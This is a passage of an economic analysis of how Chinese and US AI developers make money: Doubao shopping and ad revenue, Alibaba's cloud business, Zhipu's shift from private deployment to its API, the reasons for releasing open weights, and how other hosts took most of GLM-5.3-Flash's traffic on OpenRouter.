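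Doubao has also started offering discounts to people who haven't asked about shopping. 钛媒体 describes a test in which Doubao mentioned that the weather was getting colder and sent several Douyin coupons. Some discounts are available only in Doubao, which pays for them itself. A down jacket with a list price of 999 yuan cost 919 on Douyin and 894 through Doubao.

In the first half of 2026, users still bought only about 10 million yuan of goods a day through Doubao, less than 0.1% of Douyin's total. Doubao's income was less than 1 million yuan a day, or at most 14 cents per user per year. OpenAI spent about $4.60 on each free ChatGPT user in 2025. Doubao probably costs less to run, but this income would cover its costs only if they were less than a thirtieth of OpenAI's per user.

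Some of the sales may not be new, either. About 90% of Doubao's users also use Douyin, and some of them would have bought the same goods there without the extra discount.

A chatbot also gets fewer chances to sell. Douyin's algorithm can show a jacket to someone who wasn't thinking about clothes, whereas Doubao mostly responds to questions. ByteDance could make Doubao recommend products more often, but people may trust its answers less if they think merchants influence what it says. The average user's time in Doubao had already fallen from 144 minutes in June to 133 in September.

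### Advertising for AI-made dramas

ByteDance seems to earn much more from AI through short dramas, which are phone serials with episodes of a minute or two. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, reports that AI tools can make a drama in less than five days instead of 15 to 30, for around 100,000 yuan ($14,600), about a tenth of the usual cost.

Producers responded by releasing about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and more than 95% of the new ones were AI-generated. ByteDance can earn twice from each drama, because the producer may pay to generate video with Seedance and then buys advertising on Douyin to attract viewers. According to an industry insider cited by 张, producers of AI dramas spent about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day on ByteDance's platforms at the peak. Doubao would need at least four months to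 bring in what those producers spent in one day.

The peak figure comes from one unnamed person and is a poor basis for a yearly estimate. Producers of conventional dramas bought advertising too, so only part of the spending is a gain from AI. The spending could also fall, because viewers don't have 15 times as many hours to watch 15 times as many dramas. The average drama will probably earn less, and producers who lose money will stop advertising.

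Only the owner of an advertising platform can earn money this way. A producer could generate the same drama with MiniMax's Hailuo, but MiniMax would receive only the fee for generating the video, and ByteDance would still get the advertising money.

### Cloud computing

Alibaba has a similar advantage in cloud computing. A company that downloads one of Alibaba's free Qwen models still needs chips to run it, storage for its data and a network connection. If it rents these from Alibaba, the free model has helped sell a paid service. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that a thriving supply of open models and demand for cloud services reinforce each other.

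Alibaba's results are consistent with this. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to 张. Revenue from AI-related products was $1.8 billion and had more than doubled year on year for 12 quarters in a row. At $7.1 billion a quarter, the cloud business brings in about $28 billion a year, roughly 12 times the $2.4 billion Alibaba makes from selling access to models. Even a small increase in cloud sales could therefore be worth more to Alibaba than charging for the weights.

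However, cloud demand would have grown without open models, since companies also rent computing to run closed ones. The growth rate doesn't show how many customers came because of Qwen. Wu also has an interest in convincing shareholders that free releases are good business.

How much cloud income a developer earns from an open model depends on where people run it. If a company runs Alibaba's Qwen on Tencent's cloud, Tencent collects the rent. Alibaba can afford to lose some customers to other clouds because its own cloud business is large and also rents computing to people who use open models from Zhipu or DeepSeek, income that a developer without a cloud doesn't have.

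Cloud revenue is also expensive to earn. Alibaba spent 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) on capital investment in 2025, which contributed to a 66% fall in its net income, according to Gordon. The margin on AI computing will depend on how long the chips stay useful and how fully Alibaba can use them.

### Why Zhipu cut back private deployment

Private deployment was Zhipu's most profitable line of business, with a gross margin of 48.8% in 2025. Its share of revenue fell from 73.7% that year to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, mostly because API sales grew. Revenue from private deployment also fell, from 162 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 129 million a year later.

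Zhipu did this partly on purpose. *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了* (魏, 2026) reports that when Zhipu went public, it said it would reduce these projects because they need a lot of customised work and clients pay slowly. Each new client needs engineers to install the model, connect it to the client's systems and maintain it. According to Zhipu's interim report, the costs of this work are fairly rigid and limit economies of scale.

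The margin was also falling. Zhipu's total gross profit minus the API's share implies that private deployment had a margin of about 59% in the first half of 2025 and about 38% in the first half of 2026. The figures in 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, allow the same calculation in yuan:

| Gross profit, million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
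| Private deployment | About 96 | About 49 |
| API | About 0 | About 203 |
| Total | About 95 | About 252 |

Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50% to 26.4%, but its gross profit rose more than two and a half times. In August 2026 alone, it had API revenue of about 900 million yuan. At the first-half margin, that would have produced about 220 million yuan of gross profit, close to the 260 million it made from private deployment in all of 2025. A company with a limited number of engineers therefore had good reason to choose the API over private deployment.

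Some private-deployment clients also moved to the API. Revenue from installing general-purpose models fell from 148 million yuan to 67 million, while revenue from agents for companies rose from 14 million to 56 million. Installing a model that clients can download for free is harder to sell than software that does a particular job.

Private deployment may still suit companies that can spread its cost over other sales. In May 2026 Alibaba's cloud division began working with Tongji Hospital on medical imaging models, and ByteDance's cloud division has developed a custom model with the investment bank CICC. Both divisions can also sell computing to these clients.

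Governments are another possible market, because they often value stability over the newest or cheapest model. But AI Proem was told that Zhipu's government orders need someone with the standing of its chairman, Tang Jie, a professor who taught many of the industry's founders. Adding more people like him would be even harder than adding engineers.

### API prices since the 2024 price war

API customers pay for what they use, so a developer doesn't need subscribers to cover the cost of free users. But the 2024 price war left almost nothing to earn. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of −0.4% in the first half of 2025. ByteDance handled about half of the tokens that companies bought through Chinese public clouds that year, and earned only about $221 million from them, according to 张. If its rivals charged similar prices, the whole market was worth less than $500 million.

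Several Chinese AI companies raised prices in 2026. Gordon reported in April that Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were doing so. By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price was about double its level at the start of the year. DeepSeek raised some prices to between 3 and 12 times their earlier level without a clear fall in use, according to 硅基观察Pro's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). Prices may have room to rise further. Even after the increases, most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, while Anthropic's most expensive Claude models cost $2 to $4, according to 虎嗅网.

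Zhipu's API revenue has grown less than its reported token use and prices imply. The company said that token use had risen more than 40-fold since the start of the year while its average price doubled, which would multiply revenue by about 80. August's API revenue was about 33 times the monthly average for the second half of 2025. The token count probably includes free or heavily discounted use, such as promotions and repeated text, which AI companies usually bill at a lower rate.

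硅基观察Pro concludes from the price rises that Chinese AI is no longer growing by cutting prices. But 虎嗅网's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) describes a continuing price war, and MiniMax's accounts support that view. Its platform revenue rose eightfold to $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, overtaking the apps' $42.6 million, while the company's gross margin was 17.9%, down 11.8 percentage points from the last quarter of 2025. If the apps' margin was still 4.7%, the platform's had fallen from 69.4% to about 25%. The platform could have kept its old margin only if the apps had made a gross loss of about $30 million.

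The two accounts are compatible if pricing power differs from model to model. Zhipu and DeepSeek could charge more because programmers wanted their models and computing was scarce, while MiniMax apparently had to accept lower margins to win business customers. Zhipu's pricing power may not last. In late August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter model at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, with temporary discounts that halved that price.

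API customers are also free to leave. Zhipu books about 90% of its revenue when customers use the service, so most of its income depends on their continued use. At the end of June, customers had paid 302 million yuan in advance, equal to about ten days of sales at August's pace. Other companies can host Zhipu's open-weight models, so customers can change supplier and keep using the same model.

Chip supply also limits API sales. When demand exceeds capacity, a developer has to turn customers away or take computing power from research. DeepSeek also has to run a free chatbot. Rhodium Group estimates the company's gross margin at 45%, far below the 70 to 80% estimated for its API. The chatbot may absorb much of the API's profit, and the two estimates may define costs differently.

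### Advertising and subscriptions in the US

American developers rely mainly on subscriptions and API contracts. OpenAI added advertising to ChatGPT early in 2026 and 200 days later was earning more than $1 billion a year from it, according to 钛媒体. That is about 2% of the company's revenue. Anthropic used its Super Bowl commercial to promote Claude as ad-free, so by selling ads OpenAI may lose some customers who would otherwise pay.

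OpenAI earns about a dollar a year from advertising per weekly user, roughly seven times what Doubao earns from shopping. That is still modest compared with subscriptions, even in poorer countries. In India, where the Go plan costs about $5 a month, OpenAI would earn a dollar per user if only 1.7% of users subscribed all year. Advertising would suit countries where a smaller share of users will pay, but advertisers usually pay less to reach people there too.

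The American market also has richer business customers, which 虎嗅网 argues matters more than any difference in technology. Software and finance companies, which make up a larger share of the market in the US than in China, have high profits and gain a lot from AI. Typical Chinese customers are manufacturers and wholesalers, which save less by using it. Some large Chinese companies clearly pay for AI, so the argument is stronger for the average customer than for the best ones.

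American firms that sell only models are in a difficult position too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 60% of the world's cloud market, and The Bamboo Works points out that independent AI platforms struggle to match their prices for bundles of computing, models and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic are better protected because nobody else can download their best models and sell them for less.

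### Firms that can afford to wait

Selling chatbot subscriptions to consumers works best where incomes are high and the paid product is clearly better than the free ones. Where good chatbots are free, as in China, chat is more useful for attracting customers to other products, and companies have a better chance of charging for programming, video or office tools. API sales can support a specialist in either kind of market if its model is good enough that customers will pay more than it costs to provide.

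A company with another business can keep a chatbot free for years while it looks for a way to make money from it. If each of Doubao's roughly 400 million users cost as much to serve as a free ChatGPT user, the bill would be about $1.8 billion a year. That is more than twice MiniMax's annualised revenue of about $800 million. ByteDance earned about $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026, even after heavy spending on AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It can also benefit from gains in advertising or shopping that a firm like MiniMax would never receive.

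There are limits to how long China's large technology companies will fund free models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the figure was −16 billion yuan, according to Rhodium Group, which warns that weak consumer spending in China also reduces the online shopping and advertising profits that help pay for AI. Alibaba is already under pressure to earn more from its models. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team and strongly supported open releases, left after a disagreement with Eddie Wu, who wanted to push harder for revenue, according to AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*. A rich parent company can keep a model free for longer than a start-up can, but it can also decide to stop well before it runs short of money.

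## Why a developer gives its model weights away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other hosts can sell the same model and large customers can run it themselves. A developer that does this for commercial reasons expects to gain more than it loses:

profit from new customers + extra profit on complements > profit on lost sales

Complements are products that people buy together, such as an AI model and the cloud computing that runs it. A developer that releases its weights loses sales when people who would have paid it for access run the free weights themselves or use another host instead. It loses few sales where few people would have paid.

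### Two markets of 100 users

Suppose a developer makes $10 a month in profit on each paying user. In one market, 40 of every 100 users would pay for a closed model, and in another only 3 would. If the developer releases the weights, it loses half of its paying users' spending as they switch to free copies and other hosts. In each market, the release also brings in two business customers, worth $10 each, and $10 of profit from renting computers to people who run the model.

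| Monthly profit | 40 would pay | 3 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept private | $400 | $30 |
| Lost sales | −$200 | −$15 |
| New customers | +$20 | +$20 |
| Extra profit on complements | +$10 | +$10 |
| Weights released | $230 | $45 |

The release costs the developer $170 a month in the first market and earns it an extra $15 in the second. The developer stands to lose $5 from each user who would have paid, so gains of $30 cover the loss only if no more than six users in 100 would have paid.

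A developer with few paying customers loses little money by releasing its weights, but it may not profit either. If the release had brought in one new customer and no computer rental income, the developer would have gained $10 and lost $15. Even the successful release leaves it with only $45 a month, which may not pay for the next model.

The two columns could also describe two developers in the same country, a market leader with 40 paying users and a newcomer with 3. The important difference is how much each would lose by giving its weights away, which depends on its own sales as well as on the country's habits of paying for software.

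A developer also can't release its weights in only one country, so if it sells in both markets, it has to count its losses and gains in both. It would lose $215 to gain $60. A newcomer with three paying customers in each market would lose $30 to gain the same $60. OpenAI therefore risks far more by releasing its best model than a Chinese start-up with few American customers does, although Americans could download either model.

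### Reach, trust and recruitment

Free weights can help a model reach developers who would never have contacted its maker. In an August 2025 interview cited by the Takshashila Institution, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin gave the example of a start-up training a legal assistant on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2, with its own tools. Moonshot earns nothing from the download, but it may be able to sell the start-up API access later.

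Trust matters more for Chinese developers because many foreign companies don't want to send their data to China, and with free weights they don't have to. AI Proem reports a common industry view that Chinese labs need brand recognition and a community of users, which a closed Chinese model would struggle to earn.

Running a Chinese open model privately, even in the US, doesn't remove problems that come with its weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that Chinese models may censor some topics and cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's open models were more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

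Outsiders also improve open models. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. But much of the benefit goes to other companies. ByteDance built a popular video-captioning model on Qwen, and DeepSeek built one of its smaller reasoning models on it. Yang said publishing weights does not help Moonshot improve its base model.

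Open releases more clearly benefit the Chinese industry as a whole. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, compares the industry to a study group whose members build on each other's public releases. However, a lab can use its rivals' weights without publishing its own, so the shared benefit is a weak reason for any one company to release its weights.

Openness may help with hiring too. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect". Luong argues that popular open models help new companies attract talent, capital and customers, and cites MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it went public and whose share price doubled on the first day. Investors had other reasons to buy the shares, including MiniMax's apps, so the listing doesn't show how much its open models were worth. Lin Junyang's departure from Alibaba suggests that some leading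 researchers care about open releases, but one case can't show how many do.

### Selling what goes with a free model

Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) explains why a company benefits when complements, the products people buy alongside its own, get cheaper. Cheaper flights to Miami bring more visitors who need hotel rooms, so hotel owners want flights to cost as little as possible. Spolsky, a programmer, wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", which means encouraging enough competition in those products to push their prices close to cost.

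Microsoft did this with personal computers. When it licensed its operating system to IBM, it kept the right to sell the same system to other manufacturers. Hundreds of companies copied IBM's machine, computers became cheap, and each one needed an operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 to sell the server software that delivers web pages.

The strategy works only if the company has something left to sell. Netscape's server business did poorly, and its later owner dropped it. Sun Microsystems sold computers but promoted Java, a system that let programs run on any maker's machines. Customers then had less reason to choose Sun's hardware, and Spolsky thought Sun was undermining its own business.

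Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, agrees with Eddie Wu that open models create demand for the company's cloud. In 2026 he added that companies selling only models struggle to make money from open source, while companies with products ranging from cloud computing to apps can benefit. Tsai has a stake in this argument, but it is consistent with how Alibaba and MiniMax earn their money.

A free model can also force a rival to cut its price. Suppose a company gets $100 a month of value from the best closed model and $40 from the best free one, which costs $5 to run. The closed developer can charge at most $65. If someone releases a free model worth $70 with the same running cost, that limit falls to $35.

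The customer keeps the $30 saving. Alibaba might recover some of it if the customer spends more on its cloud services. A firm such as Moonshot has no cloud business, and releasing the weights would also limit what it could charge for its own API. The Takshashila Institution lists pushing down American developers' prices among its five explanations for China's open models, but that alone is a poor reason for a company that sells only models to give away its weights.

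Switching to a free product can still be expensive. Spolsky observed that Sun's free office software couldn't displace Microsoft Office because people had to learn a new program and convert their files. A company that switches to an open-weight model likewise has to test the model and adapt its own software, which protects some of the closed developers' income.

### Pirated copies of Windows

Software makers faced a similar choice long before AI. In May 1998, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, told students in Seattle that people in China bought about three million computers a year but didn't pay for the software. China accounted for well under 1% of Microsoft's sales. Gates said that as long as people there were going to steal software, "we want them to steal ours", and predicted that Microsoft would find a way to collect payment within the next decade (*The Bill & Warren Show*,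 Fortune, 1998).

Piracy also kept free competitors out. In 2006 a pirated copy of Windows cost about 60 cents on the street in China, where the government was promoting a local version of Linux, a free operating system. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times article *How Piracy Opens Doors for Windows* (2006) that people would switch to open source if Microsoft cracked down.

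Conner and Rumelt's *Software Piracy* (1991) had already shown that leaving a program unprotected can lower its price and raise its maker's profits, even if many people copy it. The result depends on a network effect, meaning that a program becomes more useful to each person as others use it. For example, colleagues can share files and help each other learn. Copiers add to the number of users, so buyers are willing to pay more.

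AcaWiki's *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, a summary of a later article, limits the earlier result to cases where the network effect is strong and protection drives copiers away rather than turning them into buyers.

Suppose three companies would each pay $10 for a program that only they use, and 10 cents more for every additional user. They won't risk using illegal copies. If 97 other people copy the program, each company will pay $19.70, and the publisher will earn about $59 instead of $30. But if copy protection would turn three of the copiers into buyers and make the rest stop using the program, the publisher would earn about $62, from six customers paying $10.30 each. So the publisher's best choice can depend on a few copiers, even when almost nobody pays.

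Takeyama (1994), in *The Welfare Implications of Unauthorized Reproduction of Intellectual Property*, added that copying works like charging two prices. People who value the program highly buy it, and the others get it for free. Both groups and the publisher can end up better off. But King and Lampe (2003) argued that a publisher may not need to tolerate copying if it can charge different prices directly.

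Peitz and Waelbroeck (2003) surveyed this research in *Piracy of Digital Products* and concluded that economic models with network effects suit software well. In models without network effects, where buyers already know what a product is worth, copying usually reduces profits.

Poddar and Lu (2017), in *Impact of Network Externality on End-User Piracy*, dispute even the result for strong network effects. In their model, a publisher gains by tolerating copies only if customers differ widely in how much they value the program and copyright protection is weak. A stronger network effect makes tolerance less likely, because an extra copier benefits other copiers as much as buyers, so the paid version gains no advantage. The case for tolerating copies therefore depends on how much more buyers gain from a large user base than copiers do.

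Microsoft's experience in China gives the strategy mixed support. People kept using Windows, but 66% of the software installed on Chinese PCs in 2017 was unlicensed, almost two decades after Gates spoke. Fortune (2018) reported that piracy was still costing Microsoft some business revenue there, although the company increasingly used Windows to attract customers to its paid cloud services.

Open weights resemble pirated Windows in that additional copies cost the developer nothing, and many users would never have paid. But the network effect is probably weaker than it was for Windows, because two colleagues can use different chatbots and still exchange documents. People who use the same model mainly share tools and experience with it.

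Microsoft also kept the legal right to sue sellers of illegal copies, and it could ask companies to replace those copies with paid ones. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence gives up these options for the released model, so it has to earn money from hosting, other products or a later model. Other companies can also legally sell access to the released model, in competition with the developer's own hosting.

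### A formal model of openness

Economists have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies three companies over two periods. An established developer supplies a model, a second company (the deployer) adapts it into an app for the public, and a rival developer arrives in the second period.

The established developer moves first. It chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, for example by publishing weights, documentation and tools. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and users decide how much to use the app. In the second period both developers make offers, and the deployer chooses one developer's model and adapts it.

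Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper:

first-period cost = cQ² / (1 + η)

Here Q is the deployer's effort, which also sets the quality of the app, c is the basic cost of adaptation, and η (eta) measures openness. Using the model also teaches the deployer how to get more out of it, which lowers the cost of staying with the same developer. But published tools and methods make the rival's model easier to adapt as well. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the first one when

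kQ ≥ η

where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. Openness therefore helps the developer now and makes its customer easier to lose later. The best strategy depends on k. With the numbers in one of the paper's examples, the three strategies work out as follows:

| Strength of learning, k | Strategy | First fee | Openness, from 0 to 1.5 | Deployer's choice later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
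| Below 0.19 | "Harvest" | High | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | "Defend" | High | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | "Dominate" | Low | 1.14, rising to 1.5 | Stays |

When the deployer learns little, it will probably leave anyway, so the developer opens its model fully and earns what it can at the high fee. When learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer is worth keeping, and the developer withholds information to make the rival less attractive. When learning is strongest, the developer charges less and opens its model again, because heavy early use gives the deployer a reason to stay.

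The model's main result is that openness can fall and then rise as learning gets stronger. But it has one deployer and identical users, and each unit of use brings the deployer the same revenue everywhere, so it can't account for differences between buyers in different countries. Running it separately for China and the US would not fix this, because a developer that publishes its weights makes one choice for the whole world.

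Xu and colleagues also assume that the developer controls the price of access to its model. No other host can then sell the same model for less, so openness never reduces the developer's current income. Their analysis therefore fits the publishing of tools and documentation better than the publishing of weights. Its condition for release includes the customers a release could help a competitor win later, but omits the sales the developer immediately loses to other hosts.

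### Firms that trail the leaders

A rival explanation is that companies open their models when they are behind, wherever they are based. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches this result for a developer that shares revenue with a specialist company that adapts its model. As the developer opens its model, it gives up part of its share, but it gains reputation and passes the cost of running the model to others.

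A developer with a weak model needs the specialist to improve it, which is easier if the model is at least partly open. A developer with a strong model can sell it as it is, so it generally prefers to keep the model closed. Qiu and colleagues found that better models also tended to be more closed in real releases.

In March 2024, when his company Moonshot still kept Kimi closed, Yang said that releasing a leading model would probably be irrational and that trailing companies might do it instead. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2's weights, and he called the decision a mixture of belief and market strategy.

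This explanation fits the release condition, because a company that trails usually has fewer paying customers to lose. Low payment in China can't be the whole reason for releasing weights, because Alibaba now keeps a growing number of its flagship Qwen models closed while releasing others, although its home market hasn't become rich.

One lab that releases its model weights can also make it hard for its competitors to stop releasing theirs. The newsletter AI Proem describes this as a game in which two leading labs would both keep their models private, but with three or more, one may publish its model to deny the others their profits. The newsletter's sources expect at least one strong open model to survive in China, which would limit what closed models can charge. The argument applies best to labs with models of similar quality, so OpenAI and Anthropic face less of this pressure.

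### Chip shortages

US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so a developer without enough chips to serve all its users may publish the weights and let other companies run the model. The Takshashila Institution doubts that this is the main reason for open releases. It points to spare computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and to Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China and also releases the most models. Meta, which faced no export controls, also published the weights of its Llama models.

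But spare capacity in one place doesn't help a lab that lacks suitable chips elsewhere. The 20 to 30% utilisation rate that Luong cites dates from July 2025 and covers data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. A year later, Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions and Zhipu couldn't meet demand for one of its plans. Alibaba's releases are also weak evidence about these firms, because it has a cloud business that gains from openness.

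A shortage of computing capacity reduces the sales a developer loses by releasing its weights. If Moonshot has to turn a customer away, it loses nothing when another host serves them. But a shortage also lets a developer raise its prices, as Zhipu did, and releasing the weights lets hosts with spare chips undercut those prices. A shortage is therefore a good reason to release a model only if the developer couldn't have sold its limited capacity for much more by keeping the model closed.

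### Support from the Chinese state

China's government has encouraged open AI platforms since its 2017 development plan. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, according to Luong, and some provinces have offered to halve data centres' electricity bills. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

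State support probably helped, but it doesn't explain the timing of individual decisions. Moonshot was still keeping Kimi closed seven years after the policy began. The Takshashila Institution found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and thinks officials embraced open models after seeing how well the world received them.

Many subsidies would also help a closed developer. Cheap electricity and computing vouchers lower the cost of training whether or not the company publishes its weights. The government also pays part of the cost of API access because Chinese users are reluctant to buy software, which increases the sales a developer could lose by releasing its weights.

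China's official support for open weights could end. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models freely. The Takshashila Institution expects gradual restrictions from about late 2028, perhaps beginning with a six-month delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights. It thinks Beijing would first wait until the industry had shrunk to a few large companies and foreign customers depended on Chinese clouds. The date is very uncertain because the forecast rests on the institute's own reasoning about incentives.

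### What American and European companies do

If low payment at home were the only reason to release weights, companies in rich countries wouldn't do it. Several have, though usually not with their best models:

| Company | What it has released | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | Llama weights through 2025, but not those of Muse Spark in April 2026 | Outside developers, with few model sales to lose before 2026 |
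| Nvidia (US) | A growing family of open models called Nemotron | More demand for its chips and software |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss in August 2025, with its flagship models still closed | Users who want to run a model themselves |
| Google (US) | Less capable open models alongside stronger closed ones | Reach among developers |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large, with limits on commercial use | Reach, while it can still charge companies |
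| Thinking Machines (US) | Its first model, in July 2026, built for customers to adapt | Attention for a new company |

The facts in the table come from Xu and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026). The gains are mostly inferred from each company's business.

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that profits by selling a complement to AI models. Every popular model needs chips, so Nvidia can benefit even if customers choose another company's model. Cloud and hardware companies were among those that signed a July 2026 industry letter arguing that open weights give customers more control and make it easier to change supplier.

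Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, resembles the newcomer in the 100-user example because it had almost no model sales to lose. OpenAI and Google have many model sales to protect, so they release the weights of models that compete less directly with their paid ones, and customers who need the best model still have to pay.

Meta is the most useful test because it changed its policy while its home market stayed the same. It earned its money from advertising, so it lost little revenue by giving Llama away. In 2026 it offered Muse Spark through its own apps and an API without releasing the weights. Meta may have wanted to sell access, or it may have decided that its research was too valuable to share with competitors. Either reason would make a release less attractive, but a change in Americans' willingness to pay is an unlikely explanation.

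Chinese developers could follow the same path as their paid business grows. In 2025 Zhipu made about 36 million yuan of gross profit on cloud and API sales of 190 million yuan, so it had little to lose by publishing its models. By August 2026 its API was earning about 900 million yuan a month. At the margin Zhipu reported for the first half of 2026, losing a tenth of those sales would cost it about 266 million yuan of gross profit a year, more than seven times what its cloud and API business made in 2025.

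## How much income free weights hand to other hosts

In August 2026, while its API sales were growing rapidly, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a light, cheap model. Less than three weeks later, other hosts were handling nearly 80% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter.

### How a host undercuts the developer

A host can load published weights onto its servers and sell access, usually without paying the developer. Its only expenses are chips, electricity and staff, while the developer also has to pay to develop its next model.

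Suppose a model costs every host 60 cents per million tokens to serve. The developer charges $1 and spends the other 40 cents on research. Other hosts undercut the developer and each other until the price is just above 60 cents. The developer can match that price and give up its research money, or stay at $1 and lose the customers who care most about price. If better chips cut one host's cost to 45 cents, the price may fall below the developer's costs.

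Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains that OpenRouter's customers connect to one API and can swap models without rewriting their software. Switching hosts for the same model is even easier, because the weights stay the same. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5%, so most of the money goes to whoever runs the model. By contrast, when a company buys the closed model Claude through a cloud platform, most of the money still reaches Anthropic, as 虎嗅网 points out.

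Some customers stay with the developer even if it costs more. They may have a contract, or they may trust the developer to run its own model properly, since some hosts compress the weights to save memory, which can make the answers worse. But price still matters a great deal. According to 张, Wu and Ho found in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Epoch AI, 6 October 2026) that a developer's own API gets a much smaller share of its model's tokens when it charges more than the cheapest host.

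### GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter

Zhipu first tested the model anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, and it quickly became popular on OpenRouter. The company then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This licence lets anyone sell access to the model without paying Zhipu.

On 26 August, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights at the same time. Other hosts were selling it within hours. There were 12 of them a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. 张 gives Zhipu's share of the tokens and the growth in total use, which are enough to work out what happened to its sales. The table sets total use at launch to 100:

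| | At launch | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Total use of the model on OpenRouter | 100 | 117 |
| Zhipu's share | 88% | 22% |
| Tokens handled by Zhipu | 88 | 26 |
| Tokens handled by other hosts | 12 | 91 |

Zhipu's daily token volume fell by about 70%, even though total use of its model rose. With a 22% share, Zhipu would have handled as many tokens as it did at launch only if total use had quadrupled.

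That much growth is possible. GLM-5.3-Flash handled 12.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 11 October, 26% more than the week before (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). At that pace, total use would grow from 117 to 400 in a little over five weeks. But few models keep growing so fast, and Zhipu's share would also have to stop falling.

Zhipu's revenue may have fallen less than its token volume. If its half-price offer ended during the 20 days, Zhipu earned twice as much per token afterwards, and its daily revenue fell by about 40%. The end of the offer could also have driven some customers away, in which case the free weights weren't the only reason for the loss.

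Zhipu's older model, GLM-5, shows a similar split. Other hosts handled about 75% of its tokens on OpenRouter in the 24 hours before 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Only eight companies offered GLM-5 there, so a developer can lose most of its traffic to a few rivals. One day's figures could be unusual, but GLM-5 had been on sale for months, which suggests that customers don't return to the developer after the excitement of a launch fades.

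### Sales that Zhipu could have kept

Not every use of Zhipu's model on another host was a lost sale for Zhipu. Some customers probably used it only because a cheap host offered it, and others would have gone to rival models even if Zhipu had kept the weights private. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which compete for the same customers, handled 41 trillion and 11.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 11 October.

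Zhipu handled about 26 units after the release. If it had kept the model closed at the same price, it would have sold more unless demand had fallen to about a quarter of its launch level. Demand for a light model with close substitutes could fall that far, but that would be a large drop for 20 days. The release therefore probably reduced Zhipu's sales on OpenRouter. Whether it was still worthwhile depends on what Zhipu gained elsewhere, such as new API customers.

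Zhipu may also have lost little money. GLM-5.3-Flash is much cheaper than GLM-5.3, and Zhipu was short of computing power, so it could have recovered some or even all of the lost income by moving the chips it no longer needed for Flash to GLM-5.3. It could not do the same if other hosts took most of the traffic for its best model.

### Customers missing from OpenRouter's figures

OpenRouter and similar marketplaces handle less than an estimated 10% of the world's tokens, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI*. Their customers have no contracts and can change supplier at any time, so competition shows up there before it affects the rest of the market. OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate Zhipu's losses among companies that buy from it directly, because a customer with its own account and support staff is less likely to move to another host to save a few cents. The available figures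 don't show how much of Zhipu's API income came through OpenRouter.

OpenRouter also leaves out most of China's domestic market, where cloud platforms such as Alibaba's Bailian sell access to GLM and DeepSeek models. These platforms already have customers' accounts and often store their data, so a model developer may find it harder to win customers from them than from a small host on OpenRouter.

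Hosts' figures also leave out companies that run the weights on their own machines. OpenRouter's figures therefore understate the share of use that earns the developer nothing, even if they overstate how many direct customers leave.

Politics can also influence the choice of host. The US put Zhipu on its "entity list" in 2025, which restricts the company's access to American technology, and several states prohibit DeepSeek on official computer networks, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*. An American company nervous about a Chinese supplier can use the same model through an American host, and Zhipu would not win that customer back by cutting its price.

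### The share of spending that reaches DeepSeek

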